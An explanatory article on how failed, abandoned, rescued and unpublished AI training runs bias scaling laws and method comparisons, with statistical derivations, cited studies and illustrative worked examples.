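# Survivorship bias from failed, abandoned and unpublished AI training runs

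## How training runs drop out of the evidence

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a selection process. In AI research, the group is every training run a laboratory starts, and the survivors are the runs that finished and appeared in a paper. Runs that failed, were stopped or were never written up leave little trace in the literature researchers use to learn how models behave as they get larger.

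The standard illustration of survivorship bias is Abraham Wald's work on aircraft damage in the Second World War. Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, knew how many aircraft flew on a mission, how many came back, and how many hits each returning plane had taken, but nothing about the hits on the lost planes. His colleague W. Allen Wallis later recalled that the military wanted to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed that hits fell evenly over the aircraft, so the parts with few holes were the ones where a hit tended to bring a plane down. Casselman warns in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that the popular story of Wald correcting the generals goes well beyond the record, because his surviving memoranda are technical estimates and give no advice on armor.

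### Runs, loss and scaling laws

A run is one attempt to train a model with fixed settings, whether or not it finishes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the prediction error. Researchers call this error the loss and measure it in nats per token. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14 percent. The loss curve plots the loss against training steps. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. A loss spike is a sudden rise from which the run may recover. A run diverges when its loss rises and does not recover.

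Large models are trained in several stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages for a family of six open models. Pretraining takes most of the computing power. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so researchers then usually look at a test score instead of the loss.

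Every training run involves randomness from sources such as the starting values of the parameters. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, apart from small irregularities in how the chips execute the work, so runs that differ only in seed are repeats of the same experiment. A sweep is a set of runs that vary one or more settings. Before choosing a batch size for its largest model, the K2 Team tested several combinations of model and batch size. For each combination, it tried nine learning rates, which set how large a step each update takes, and kept the best one.

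Nobody can afford such sweeps at the largest sizes, so researchers fit a curve to smaller runs and extend it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on these scaling laws. A common form, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra error from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra error from having only D tokens. The researcher estimates E, A, B, α and β from the runs. The exponents α and β say how fast each error shrinks: if α were 0.3, doubling the parameters would cut the second term to about 81 percent of its former size. Among the papers that gave the number of data points behind a fit, most used fewer than 50, so a handful of absent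 runs can be a sizable part of the data.

### Six exits

Divergence is the most obvious reason a run drops out of the evidence. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model four times on data with 15 percent random noise, changing only the seed. Two of the runs diverged. A paper that reported only the other two would make the training recipe look stable. Runs can also fail by getting stuck. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports that some of its runs leveled off at unusually high loss. It leaves these points out of the fitted curve, on the grounds that such failures obscure the underlying trend, and describes plans to rerun them with other seeds.

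Papers define divergence differently. Zhang and colleagues require the loss to stay more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest earlier value for at least 600 consecutive steps. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), a fine-tuning study, counts a run as diverged if its validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, exceeds 1.5 times its best earlier value even once after step 500. One run met that condition when its validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99, though it later recovered. The authors reported the first non-diverged run for each seed, and they acknowledge that they set the rule after seeing the bad run's test scores.

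Many runs end early because a person or program judges them unpromising. In *LLMZero*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents search for good reinforcement-learning settings. Every 15 minutes, an agent compares the current run with the best completed one and decides whether to continue. The agents ended 62.1 percent of runs before completion and saved an estimated 40 to 60 percent of the computing time. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) sets out a more formal procedure for sweeps, which is to train at each setting for about 30 percent of the tokens and then predict the final loss from the partial curve. The paper also shows that the loss at mid-training predicted the final loss poorly when a change of batch size also changed the timescale over which the optimizer averages its updates. When that timescale was held fixed, the ranking of the runs stayed the same throughout,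 and a quarter of the training was enough to rank them.

Hardware faults and limited budgets also end runs. The K2 Team treats hardware faults as routine and relaunches from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, losing at most 250 steps. Projects with less computing power may lose the whole run. Such losses can follow a pattern. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) covers 1,470 experiments with statistical models that predict the time until an event. Time limits, memory limits and numerical errors stopped some of the experiments, and these failures clustered in particular combinations of method and dataset.

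Engineers can also rescue a run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with something changed. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team behind Google's PaLM saw roughly 20 loss spikes, and recovered each time by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had set off the spike. The team behind Meta's OPT lowered the learning rate before restarting. Marin, a project that documents its training for others to learn from, changed the architecture of a 32-billion-parameter model after its loss became unstable between steps 70,000 and 80,000. The team added a normalization step called QK-Norm and, according to Marin's own log, continued from the old weights. The finished model was therefore trained partly with one recipe and partly with another.

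The published loss curve of a rescued run is spliced. For *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model, the K2 Team rebuilt a "clean" run by joining the checkpoints that led to the final model, and plotted its loss without the stretches that restarts had erased. *K2-Horizon* shows how much such a curve can omit, because it counts loss spikes on both the kept and the discarded branches. In the first phase of the largest model's pretraining, 184 of 267 spike episodes were on branches that the team later discarded, and in the second phase 38 of 109 were. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before the team got it past the trouble by going back to an earlier one.

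A run can also finish normally and go unpublished. Statisticians call this the file drawer, and it usually holds negative or null results. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models, complains that published reports "only show what worked". Dahl (2026) argues that, for research ideas, a published paper is "a survivor" of lab meetings, failed first attempts, funders and reviewers, so the published record shows a distribution conditional on survival. The argument applies to training runs with little change.

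Finally, a developer may finish a model and withhold it. In April 2026 Anthropic published a long evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would give only a limited set of partners access because of the model's capabilities. Outside researchers could read the results, but most could not run their own tests. Such absences can be temporary. Less than three months later, the company released a model of the same class with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI were still withholding other models in November, when Mills (2026) reported on staff concerns about them in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

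### Truncation and censoring

These exits leave different kinds of gaps in the evidence. *Distorted correlations among censored data* distinguishes truncation, where researchers have no information about the missing values, from censoring, where they have partial information. In its example of graduate admissions, rejected applicants never get graduate grades, so their grades are truncated. Admitted students mostly get As, which hides how far the best of them stand above the rest, so their grades are censored. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* explains that a machine part is censored if a technician replaces it before it breaks, because the record shows only that it lasted at least that long.

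A run that stops at 30 percent of its training, with its loss curve on file, is censored. If the researcher deletes the run from the dataset, it is truncated. Censoring is informative when the reason a run stopped is related to the result it would have had. Censoring caused by a power cut is normally uninformative. An agent that ends runs because they look weak produces informative censoring by design.

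| Exit | What may remain on record | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | The curve up to the stop, or nothing | Informative censoring with a log, truncation without one |
| Early stop of an unpromising run | A partial curve, or nothing | Informative censoring with a log, truncation without one |
| Hardware fault or spent budget | A partial curve, or nothing | Censoring with a log, truncation without one; informative if the cause is related to the outcome |
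| Rescue with changed settings | The result under the new settings | Informative censoring of the original settings |
| No publication | Nothing in public | Truncation for outsiders |
| Withheld model | The developer's account, or nothing | Partial information, or truncation for outsiders |

If a laboratory stops a training run early, keeps the logs and leaves the run out of its paper, the run is censored for the laboratory, which knows how far it got but not how it would have ended. The same run is truncated for the paper's readers, who don't know it took place.

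### The average over all runs and the average over kept runs

Let Y be the outcome of a run, for instance its final loss. E[Y] is the average of Y over every run that someone launches under given conditions (this E marks an average and has nothing to do with the constant E in the scaling law). E[Y | kept] is the average over the runs that stay in the evidence. The literature supplies the second, and readers often want the first. The difference between them is

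E[Y | kept] − E[Y] = P(lost) × (E[Y | kept] − E[Y | lost])

so it grows with the share of runs that are lost and with how unlike the kept runs they are. Take an invented case of 20 runs, of which 16 finish with an average loss of 2.5 and 4 diverge and end at 6. The average over kept runs is 2.5 and the average over all runs is 3.2. The gap of 0.7 is one fifth of 3.5.

The calculation requires choosing a value of Y for each failed run, such as the loss at the last step or the loss it would have reached if it had continued. Zhang and colleagues avoid this choice by making divergence the outcome. They repeat each experiment with 20 seeds and report the percentage of runs that diverge.

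The two averages agree when the loss of a run has nothing to do with its outcome, as when a power cut stops good and bad runs alike. A weaker condition is often enough. Suppose that runs with a high learning rate fail more often, but that among runs with the same learning rate, the lost ones are no different from the rest. Then E[Y | settings, kept] = E[Y | settings]. A researcher who has recorded the settings can compare runs that share them, and can recover the overall average by weighting each setting by its share of the original launches, provided some runs survived at every setting. The survival benchmark took a related precaution by repeating its analysis on only the datasets where every method had finished. This compares all the methods on the same datasets, but the result holds only for datasets that all of them could handle.

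Neither condition holds for the four runs of Zhang and colleagues. All four had identical settings, so no recorded setting separates the two that diverged from the two that did not. The conditions also fail for the runs in *LLMZero*, which the agents ended because their scores were lagging. Weighting each surviving result by the inverse of its chance of surviving could in principle correct the bias, but Dahl notes that nobody has observed those chances for published work. The size of the bias in practice is disputed.

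### Three target quantities

Part of that dispute is about what an estimate is meant to measure. One candidate is the frontier, the best result at each scale. Li and colleagues describe scaling laws fit only to the combination of model size (N) and amount of training data (D) with the lowest loss for each computing budget. A diverged run could not have changed that minimum, but a run stopped too early could have if it had continued. The K2 Team explicitly limits one of its own results to finished runs, reporting the best learning rates it found "among completed runs".

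The second candidate is the expected result of a finished run, E[Y | kept], where "kept" means the run reached its end. The Romanized Nepali study comes close to this by reporting one non-diverged run per seed. The third is the expected result of launching a run, E[Y], including runs that fail.

If the best of the 16 finished runs in the invented case had a loss of 2.4, the three quantities would be 2.4, 2.5 and 3.2. The last is the expected loss for a laboratory that can pay for only one run. That run's actual loss would probably not be close to 3.2, because the run would have a four-in-five chance of finishing at around 2.5 and a one-in-five chance of diverging.

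## The case for leaving failed runs out

Few authors argue at length for excluding failed runs, but many state the underlying premise that a scaling law describes well-tuned models. Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before a run, such as the learning rate and batch size. According to this argument, a run that diverges had a bad setting or a bug, so its loss doesn't show what a model of that size can achieve and doesn't belong in the fit.

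### Scaling laws as descriptions of the frontier

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). In one of their three methods, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of training, and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 budgets. These lowest losses form the frontier, so a diverged run normally doesn't change it.

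The target quantity in this argument is

L*(N,D) = min over h of E[Y | N, D, h]

where h stands for the hyperparameters and the average is over seeds. Several recent papers say that scaling laws rest on this minimum. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, write that standard laws implicitly assume optimal tuning, both in the runs behind the fit and in the larger runs that researchers want to predict. They fit their own baseline law to the lowest-loss run at each combination of model size and data, after filtering out unfinished, diverged and unstable runs. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens*, likewise says that earlier laws model performance only with optimal hyperparameters. *Skaling* (2026) uses near-optimal settings throughout so that the loss reflects the architecture "rather than hyperparameter mistuning".

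Runs with the wrong settings can distort a scaling law even when they don't diverge, and this has misled the field before. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, the plan for lowering the learning rate during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run. Partway through a schedule meant for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than a model with a shorter schedule would reach on the same data. This made short training look less effective than it was.

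### Repairs and missing values

Engineers can also often remove the cause of a failure. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) traced one source of instability to the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Under the standard rules for scaling a model, this layer's learning rate shrinks as the model gets wider. When Kalra and Barkeshli raised it in proportion to width, the instabilities disappeared. When they lowered it under a competing set of rules, the maximal update parametrization (μP), similar instabilities came back. Anyone who had included the unstable runs in a fit would have attributed to model width a problem caused by the embedding layer's learning rate.

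A failed run also has no natural final loss, and the value a researcher chooses for it can dominate the fit. Suppose a law predicts a loss of 2.5 and a diverged run ends at 6. In a least-squares fit to the logarithm of the loss, that run would add over 7,000 times as much to the total error as a run that misses its prediction by 1 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss, which grows only linearly once the error passes about 0.1 percent. With it, the diverged run would add about 90 times as much. They report that this resistance to outliers was important for predicting runs not used in the fit.

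The argument allows researchers to keep some poor runs. Schaipp adds a term for batch size to the scaling law, so runs with the wrong batch size become useful data. Using two batch sizes for each combination of model size and data, he needed only 28 percent of the runs in a full sweep to recover nearly the same rule for the best batch size. He still keeps only the best learning rate in each case. A run that finished with a mediocre loss can help locate the optimum, whereas a diverged run shows only that the setting was too far from it.

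### Success at predicting larger runs

Scaling laws fitted to the best runs have made good predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the computing power used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, would have produced a better model if it were a quarter of the size and trained on four times the data. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to the lowest-loss run across learning rates and seeds for each of 136 combinations of computing budget and model size. The law predicted the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times as much computing power as any run in the fit, with an average error of 0.26 percent and a maximum of 0.66 percent. These are percentages of the total loss, including the part that scaling cannot remove, so the errors are larger relative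 to the part that scaling can change.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, offer more direct evidence for fitting laws to the frontier. They fitted a law to the best losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the best loss at 268 million. The typical error was about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. When they used only size and data to predict every reasonably good run, it was about 0.14. Much of that larger error is the ordinary spread between settings, and the frontier was far more regular than the runs above it.

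### The best of how many runs?

Nobody observes the frontier itself. Researchers observe the best of the runs they tried, and that depends on how many they tried. Suppose that k runs at one size have independent losses from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best loss, T, is above some value y only if all k losses are above it:

P(T > y) = [1 − Φ((y − μ)/σ)]^k

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, use the same relationship, without assuming a normal distribution, to describe random searches over hyperparameters. Differentiating gives the distribution of the best loss, and its average is

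E[T] = μ − c(k)σ, where c(k) = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

and φ is the standard normal density. For k = 1 the integral is the mean of a standard normal variable, which is zero. For k = 3 it works out to c = 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Larger values need numerical integration.

| Runs tried (k) | Expected best loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | μ |
| 3 | μ − 0.85σ |
| 10 | μ − 1.54σ |
| 100 | μ − 2.51σ |

If every model size gets the same number of tries and has the same σ, every point moves down by the same amount. In practice, larger models usually get fewer tries, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that a laboratory can typically afford to train its largest models only once.

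An invented example shows how unequal numbers of runs can distort a scaling law. The frontier is the expected best of 100 runs, and the part of its loss above the irreducible error E is 1.00 nats at 100 million parameters and 0.50 at 10 billion. The exponent is then ln 2/ln 100, or 0.15, and the law predicts 0.25 nats at 1 trillion parameters. If the small model gets 100 runs but the large model gets only one, and σ = 0.02, the large model's expected loss is 2.51σ above the frontier, or 0.55. A curve through 1.00 and 0.55 is too flat. Its exponent is 0.13, and it predicts 0.30 nats at 1 trillion parameters, which makes large models look worse than they are.

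The largest size also has the most influence on the prediction. Lourie and colleagues calculate this for a straight line fitted to the logarithms of size and loss, with four evenly spaced sizes and a prediction one step beyond them. From smallest to largest, the four measurements get weights of −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. If poor tuning raises the largest model's loss by 2 percent, the predicted loss rises by about 2 percent. The same increase at the smallest size lowers the prediction by about 1 percent.

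In practice, the spread of losses varies with model size, which complicates the result. Lourie and colleagues sampled hyperparameters at random and found that at 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With four tries at each size, the chance of at least one coming that close is about 28 percent for the smaller model and 73 percent for the larger. Using the same number of tries at each size can therefore cause the opposite error, making small models look worse than they are and the curve too steep. In their experiments, no scaling law was visible with four settings per size. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256.

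The formulas from Lourie and colleagues also show how much tuning a large model needs. Near the best settings, this depends on the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss. They found that this number tends to fall as models grow, from about two to one. Let R be the range of losses in this region, and ignore the randomness from seeds. The expected gap between the best of M runs and the true optimum is R/(M+1) with two effective hyperparameters, and 2R/((M+1)(M+2)) with one. If R is the same at both sizes, a single run of a large model gets as close to its optimum, on average, as the best of two runs of a small model. Matching 100 runs of the small model takes about 13 runs of the large one. Large models therefore need fewer runs, but giving the small model 100 runs and the large model only one still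 flattens the curve.

Doing somewhat fewer runs at larger sizes is efficient, because those runs cost more. Lourie and colleagues derive how to split a fixed budget across sizes to minimize a bound on the error of the final prediction. In their example, where a run at each size costs four times as much as a run at the size below, the largest size should get about 0.8 times as many runs as the next largest. They have not yet tested this design in an experiment.

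Random seeds add a further problem. Lourie, He and Cho retrained selected image-classification models 128 times each and found that, among good settings, the results were roughly normally distributed across seeds. The best result in a large sweep is therefore partly due to a lucky seed, and its loss can be lower than the best settings give on average. This also makes heavily tuned small models look too good compared with a large model trained once.

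Uneven effort across model sizes also weakens the argument for leaving out failed runs. Dropping a diverged run leaves the minimum loss at that size unchanged only if another run at the same size succeeded. If the largest model had one run and it diverged, dropping it removes that size from the fit. Repairing and rerunning it restores the point, but unless the smaller models get the same repair, the curve combines results from two different training recipes.

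### Hyperparameter transfer as a reply

Defenders of the frontier view can answer that a single large run doesn't have to be a random draw, because researchers can tune hyperparameters on small models and use a rule to set them for larger ones. This is called hyperparameter transfer. One approach, which includes μP, rescales the model so that the best settings stay nearly constant as it grows. Another fits a curve to the best settings at small sizes and extends it. In the invented example, if transfer brought the single large run to within 0.01 nats of the frontier, the exponent would be 0.146 and the prediction 0.26 nats, close to the correct 0.25.

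Recent evidence supports this reply at moderate sizes. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) studied models that read the same limited dataset many times. They swept learning rate and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update) at 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of passes over the data. They then fitted a rule for choosing the best settings, leaving out six combinations where the sweep had not clearly captured them. Under this rule, doubling the model size raises the best weight decay by about 32 percent. To test the rule on a model with 398 million parameters, they refitted it using only runs with at most one sixteenth of that model's computing budget. The refitted rule chose near-optimal settings, which worked much better than keeping the small model's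 settings.

Fixed settings can make a loss curve rise as well as flatten. Baron and colleagues found that a scaling law from an earlier recipe, which used the same hyperparameters at every size, predicted that the best achievable loss would start to rise as the computing budget grew. They attribute this to both the fixed hyperparameters and the lack of ensembling (averaging the predictions of several models). Their full recipe changed both and used more computing power, so its reduction in loss from 3.35 nats to under 3.20 doesn't measure the value of transfer alone.

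Transfer also works better if small mistakes in the learning rate matter less as models grow. Kalra and Barkeshli measure this with an exponent, κ, for how sharply the loss curves upward around the best learning rate as width increases, after rescaling for changes in the loss and the best learning rate. A negative κ means that these mistakes matter less at larger widths, and in one of their μP experiments κ was −2.64. However, weight decay made transfer less robust when they increased the data in proportion to the number of parameters, a common way to train language models. They also note that the theory behind μP assumes a fixed dataset and a number of training steps that is small compared with the width, and that real training runs satisfy neither assumption.

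*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives formal conditions under which a search over one fixed grid of settings comes close to the optimum at every width. It adds that these conditions don't guarantee any saving over tuning the large model directly, because they don't determine how quickly the best settings converge as the width grows.

Checking a transferred setting properly requires a sweep at the target size, which Baron and colleagues were able to run at 398 million parameters. When a laboratory can train a model only once, it can only check whether the loss lands on the predicted curve. That check can miss a steady decline in tuning quality. If each larger model in the fit was tuned slightly less well than the last, the curve would include that decline. It could then correctly predict the loss of the next undertuned model while overstating the lowest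 loss that a model of that size could reach.

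## The case that missing runs change the conclusions

A fit to the frontier estimates how good a model of a given size can get once someone has found the right settings. A laboratory deciding whether to launch a run needs to know what result to expect and how much it will spend before it has a usable model, and failed runs affect both. Leaving them out can also distort published curves and reverse comparisons between methods when failure rates differ by scale or by method.

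The final run usually accounts for a small part of what a company spends on computing for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so these figures don't measure spending on failed runs. But a laboratory that had to repeat all of this work would pay roughly four to ten times the price of the final run. Denain and Wu add that a follower who already knows what works could pay much less.

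How much failures matter also depends on how many attempts a laboratory can make. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best result after n random trials of the hyperparameters, for every n up to the number tried. With one trial, this is the average over all trials, including the bad ones. In the paper's test on classifying sentences by sentiment, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network did better with more. Failures quickly have less effect on the expected best result as the number of trials grows. If each trial has a 30 percent chance of failing, the chance that every trial fails is 30 percent with one trial and 0.2 percent with five. The frontier view therefore suits small models better than the largest ones, which may get only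 one run.

### Dropping runs above a loss limit

A simple model gives the size of the bias. Suppose that final losses at one model size follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that researchers drop every run that ends more than z standard deviations above the mean. They keep a share Φ(z) of the runs, and the average loss of those runs is

E[Y | kept] = μ + (σ/Φ(z)) ∫ t φ(t) dt

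with the integral running from −∞ to z. The derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t), so the integral equals −φ(z), and

E[Y | kept] = μ − σφ(z)/Φ(z)

| Limit (z) | Runs lost | Survivors' average, relative to the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.055σ too low |
| 1 | 16% | 0.29σ too low |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80σ too low |

The surviving runs also vary less than the full set does. When half the runs are missing, the standard deviation of the rest is 0.60σ, so error bars calculated from them will be too narrow.

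This formula treats lost runs as the worst results in an ordinary spread. That suits runs discarded for a mediocre loss, but a diverged run that ends at 6 nats is far outside any such spread. Leaving it out can create a much larger gap between the average over kept runs and the average over all launches, as in the invented example of 20 runs.

### The effect on a scaling exponent

The bias changes the slope of a scaling law if the share of lost runs changes with scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the reducible loss (the part above the irreducible error E) falls from 1.0 to 0.7 nats as scale rises a thousandfold. The true exponent is then ln(1/0.7)/ln 1000, or about 0.052. Suppose also that σ is 0.02 at both ends, and that the share of runs lost to the limit rises from 2.3 percent at the small end to 50 percent at the large end. The surviving runs then average 0.999 at the small end and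 0.684 at the large end, which gives an exponent of about 0.055.

Extrapolation magnifies this small change. On the true curve, lowering the reducible loss to 0.49 nats takes another thousandfold increase in scale. On the curve fitted to the surviving runs, it takes about a 440-fold increase, so a laboratory using that curve would plan for less than half the scale it needed.

The effect may be smaller than this in practice. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation σ of about 0.008 across five repeats of a 300-million-parameter model with well-chosen settings. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but with that value the exponent would move only from 0.052 to 0.053. A σ of 0.02 is more plausible when the runs also differ in their settings. Other choices in the fit can also matter more than the missing runs. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language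 Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent of a single power law ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 on the same data, depending on the upper bound for the assumed irreducible loss. One reply is that a researcher can vary that bound and see the effect, but can't do the same with runs that are missing from the file. Collecting more runs under the same rule doesn't remove the bias, because the new survivors share it.

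The direction of the bias depends on where the limit removes most runs. Losing more runs at the large end steepens the curve, so scaling appears to reduce loss more than it does. A single fixed limit can instead flatten the curve. For example, dropping every run with a loss above 3 nats would mostly remove small models, whose losses are higher to begin with. Astronomers call a similar problem Malmquist bias, in which faint objects enter a sample only when chance makes them look brighter. *A Bayesian approach to linear regression in astronomy* (2015) simulated it by keeping only objects whose measured response passed a cutoff. The true slope was 1, but an ordinary fit gave an average slope of 0.90.

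Tuning small models better than large ones also flattens the curve. The table continues the illustrative example, with the average over all runs as the target.

| How the two points arise | Small end | Large end | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs at both ends | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.052 |
| 2.3% lost at the small end, 50% at the large end | 0.999 | 0.684 | 0.055 |
| 50% lost at the small end, 2.3% at the large end | 0.984 | 0.699 | 0.050 |
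| Best of 5 at the small end, 50% lost at the large end | 0.977 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| Best of 100 at the small end, 50% lost at the large end | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.048 |

With five tries at the small end, the two errors happen to cancel. With 100 tries, the curve is too flat even though half the large runs are missing. The sign of the net error in a published scaling law depends on how many runs the researchers tried and lost at each size, so we can't determine it from theory alone.

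### Comparing methods that fail at different rates

In statistics, an influential 1996 simulation study by Peduzzi and colleagues supported a rule that logistic regression needs at least ten events, such as deaths, for each variable in the model. Other papers have cited the study more than 8,000 times, according to *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024). Later researchers found that its result depended on how it had handled simulations that didn't converge. These failures came from samples in which the variables predict the outcome perfectly, so the method has no finite estimate. Such samples are more common when there are few events, so the failure rate varied with the number of events per variable, which was the quantity under study. The same problem would arise in a scaling study if larger models diverged more often.

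Deleting failed runs can make the method that failed look better than it is. If a method breaks down on the hardest datasets and researchers drop only its missing results, its average covers easier data than its rivals' averages do. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of software that selects and tunes models automatically, found that failures were associated with features of the data such as size and class imbalance, which may make a task harder. Researchers could instead drop a problem for every method whenever one of them fails on it, but Dolan and Moré point out in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* that this penalizes the most robust programs, which lose credit for the hard problems they solved.

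Researchers seldom explain which of these they did. Pawel and colleagues reviewed 482 simulation studies from four journals, and only 23 percent mentioned failures of this kind. Of the studies reviewed, 81 gave some indication of how the researchers had handled the failures. In 43 percent of those 81, the researchers dropped only the failing method's results, and in 80 percent they gave no clear reason for their choice.

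A comparison can also mislead when only one side has been filtered. Dahl raises this objection to a paper that compared research ideas from language models with published human papers, and he recommends comparing both at the same stage. A lab that compares its own first attempts with a rival's published runs has the same problem, even if the two labs' training recipes fail equally often.

However, failed runs don't always change a benchmark's conclusions. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, 154 of the 1,470 experiments (about 10 percent) failed, but the main findings stayed the same when the analysis covered only the datasets that every method had completed.

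### The cost of one success

A method that fails often can still be the better choice if its successful runs are good enough. One way to weigh the two is to add up everything a laboratory spends until its first success. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, use this approach to compare optimization algorithms. If each run succeeds with probability p and the laboratory starts again after every failure, it should expect (1 − p)/p failures before a success. The expected cost is

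E[cost] = C_s + ((1 − p)/p) × C_f

where C_s is the average cost of a successful run and C_f the average cost of a failed one. If the two are equal, the expected cost is C_s/p.

In another illustrative example, method A succeeds in 90 percent of runs and reaches a loss of 2.50, while method B succeeds in 60 percent and reaches 2.47. A paper that reported only finished runs would put B ahead by 0.03 nats. If every run uses the same compute, whether or not it fails, a success takes an average of 1.11 runs with A and 1.67 with B, so B needs 1.5 times as much compute per success.

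For a fair comparison, A should get that extra compute too. If A's reducible loss is 0.8 nats and falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, multiplying the compute by 1.5 multiplies the reducible loss by 1.5^(−0.05), or 0.980, which lowers A's loss to 2.484. B still wins, but by less than half the original margin. If B succeeded only 30 percent of the time, it would need three times the compute. With that much compute, A would reach 2.457 and beat B. The methods break even when B succeeds about 42 percent of the time.

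That threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. It ranges from 41 to 54 percent for exponents between 0.048 and 0.074, the range in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*. The time at which runs fail matters even more. If engineers could recognize a failure after a fifth of the run, a success with B would take only 1.43 times the compute of a success with A at the 30 percent rate, and B would be the better choice after all. Hansen and colleagues note that their own measure can also change a great deal depending on the rule for ending unsuccessful attempts.

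The formula also assumes that restarts are independent and have the same chance of success. A new seed may help if a run failed by chance, but it won't fix a faulty recipe, and engineers who learn from a failure may do better the next time. The expected cost of a success is also irrelevant to a laboratory that can pay for only one run. Choosing B would leave it with a 40 percent chance of having no usable model, compared with 10 percent for A.

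Measuring such rates takes many runs. Hansen and colleagues point out that four successes in 15 attempts are not significantly different from none in 15. Nine successes in ten would not differ significantly from six in ten either (p = 0.30 in a two-sided Fisher's exact test). Zhang and colleagues used 20 seeds for each setting, but even with that many runs per method, 18 successes against 12 would give p = 0.06.

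### Why failures should rank last

When researchers average a fixed set of runs, the loss they assign to failures can largely determine the result, as it can in a curve fit. If a diverged run counts as 6 nats, method A averages 2.85 and method B, at its original 60 percent success rate, averages 3.88. If it counts as 10.4, the averages are 3.29 and 5.64. A has the lower average whenever the assigned loss is above 2.56, and the 0.03-nat difference between the methods' finished runs has little effect.

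The higher figure follows a real convention. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) measures how much a badly chosen learning rate harms a model's performance. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues train the model at seven learning rates, cap each final loss at the loss before training, and average the distance from the best result. With their vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln 32,101, or about 10.4 nats. The cap keeps one exploding run from making the average infinite, and it lets failures count toward a measure of sensitivity. It doesn't show how bad a failed run is for a laboratory compared with a mediocre one.

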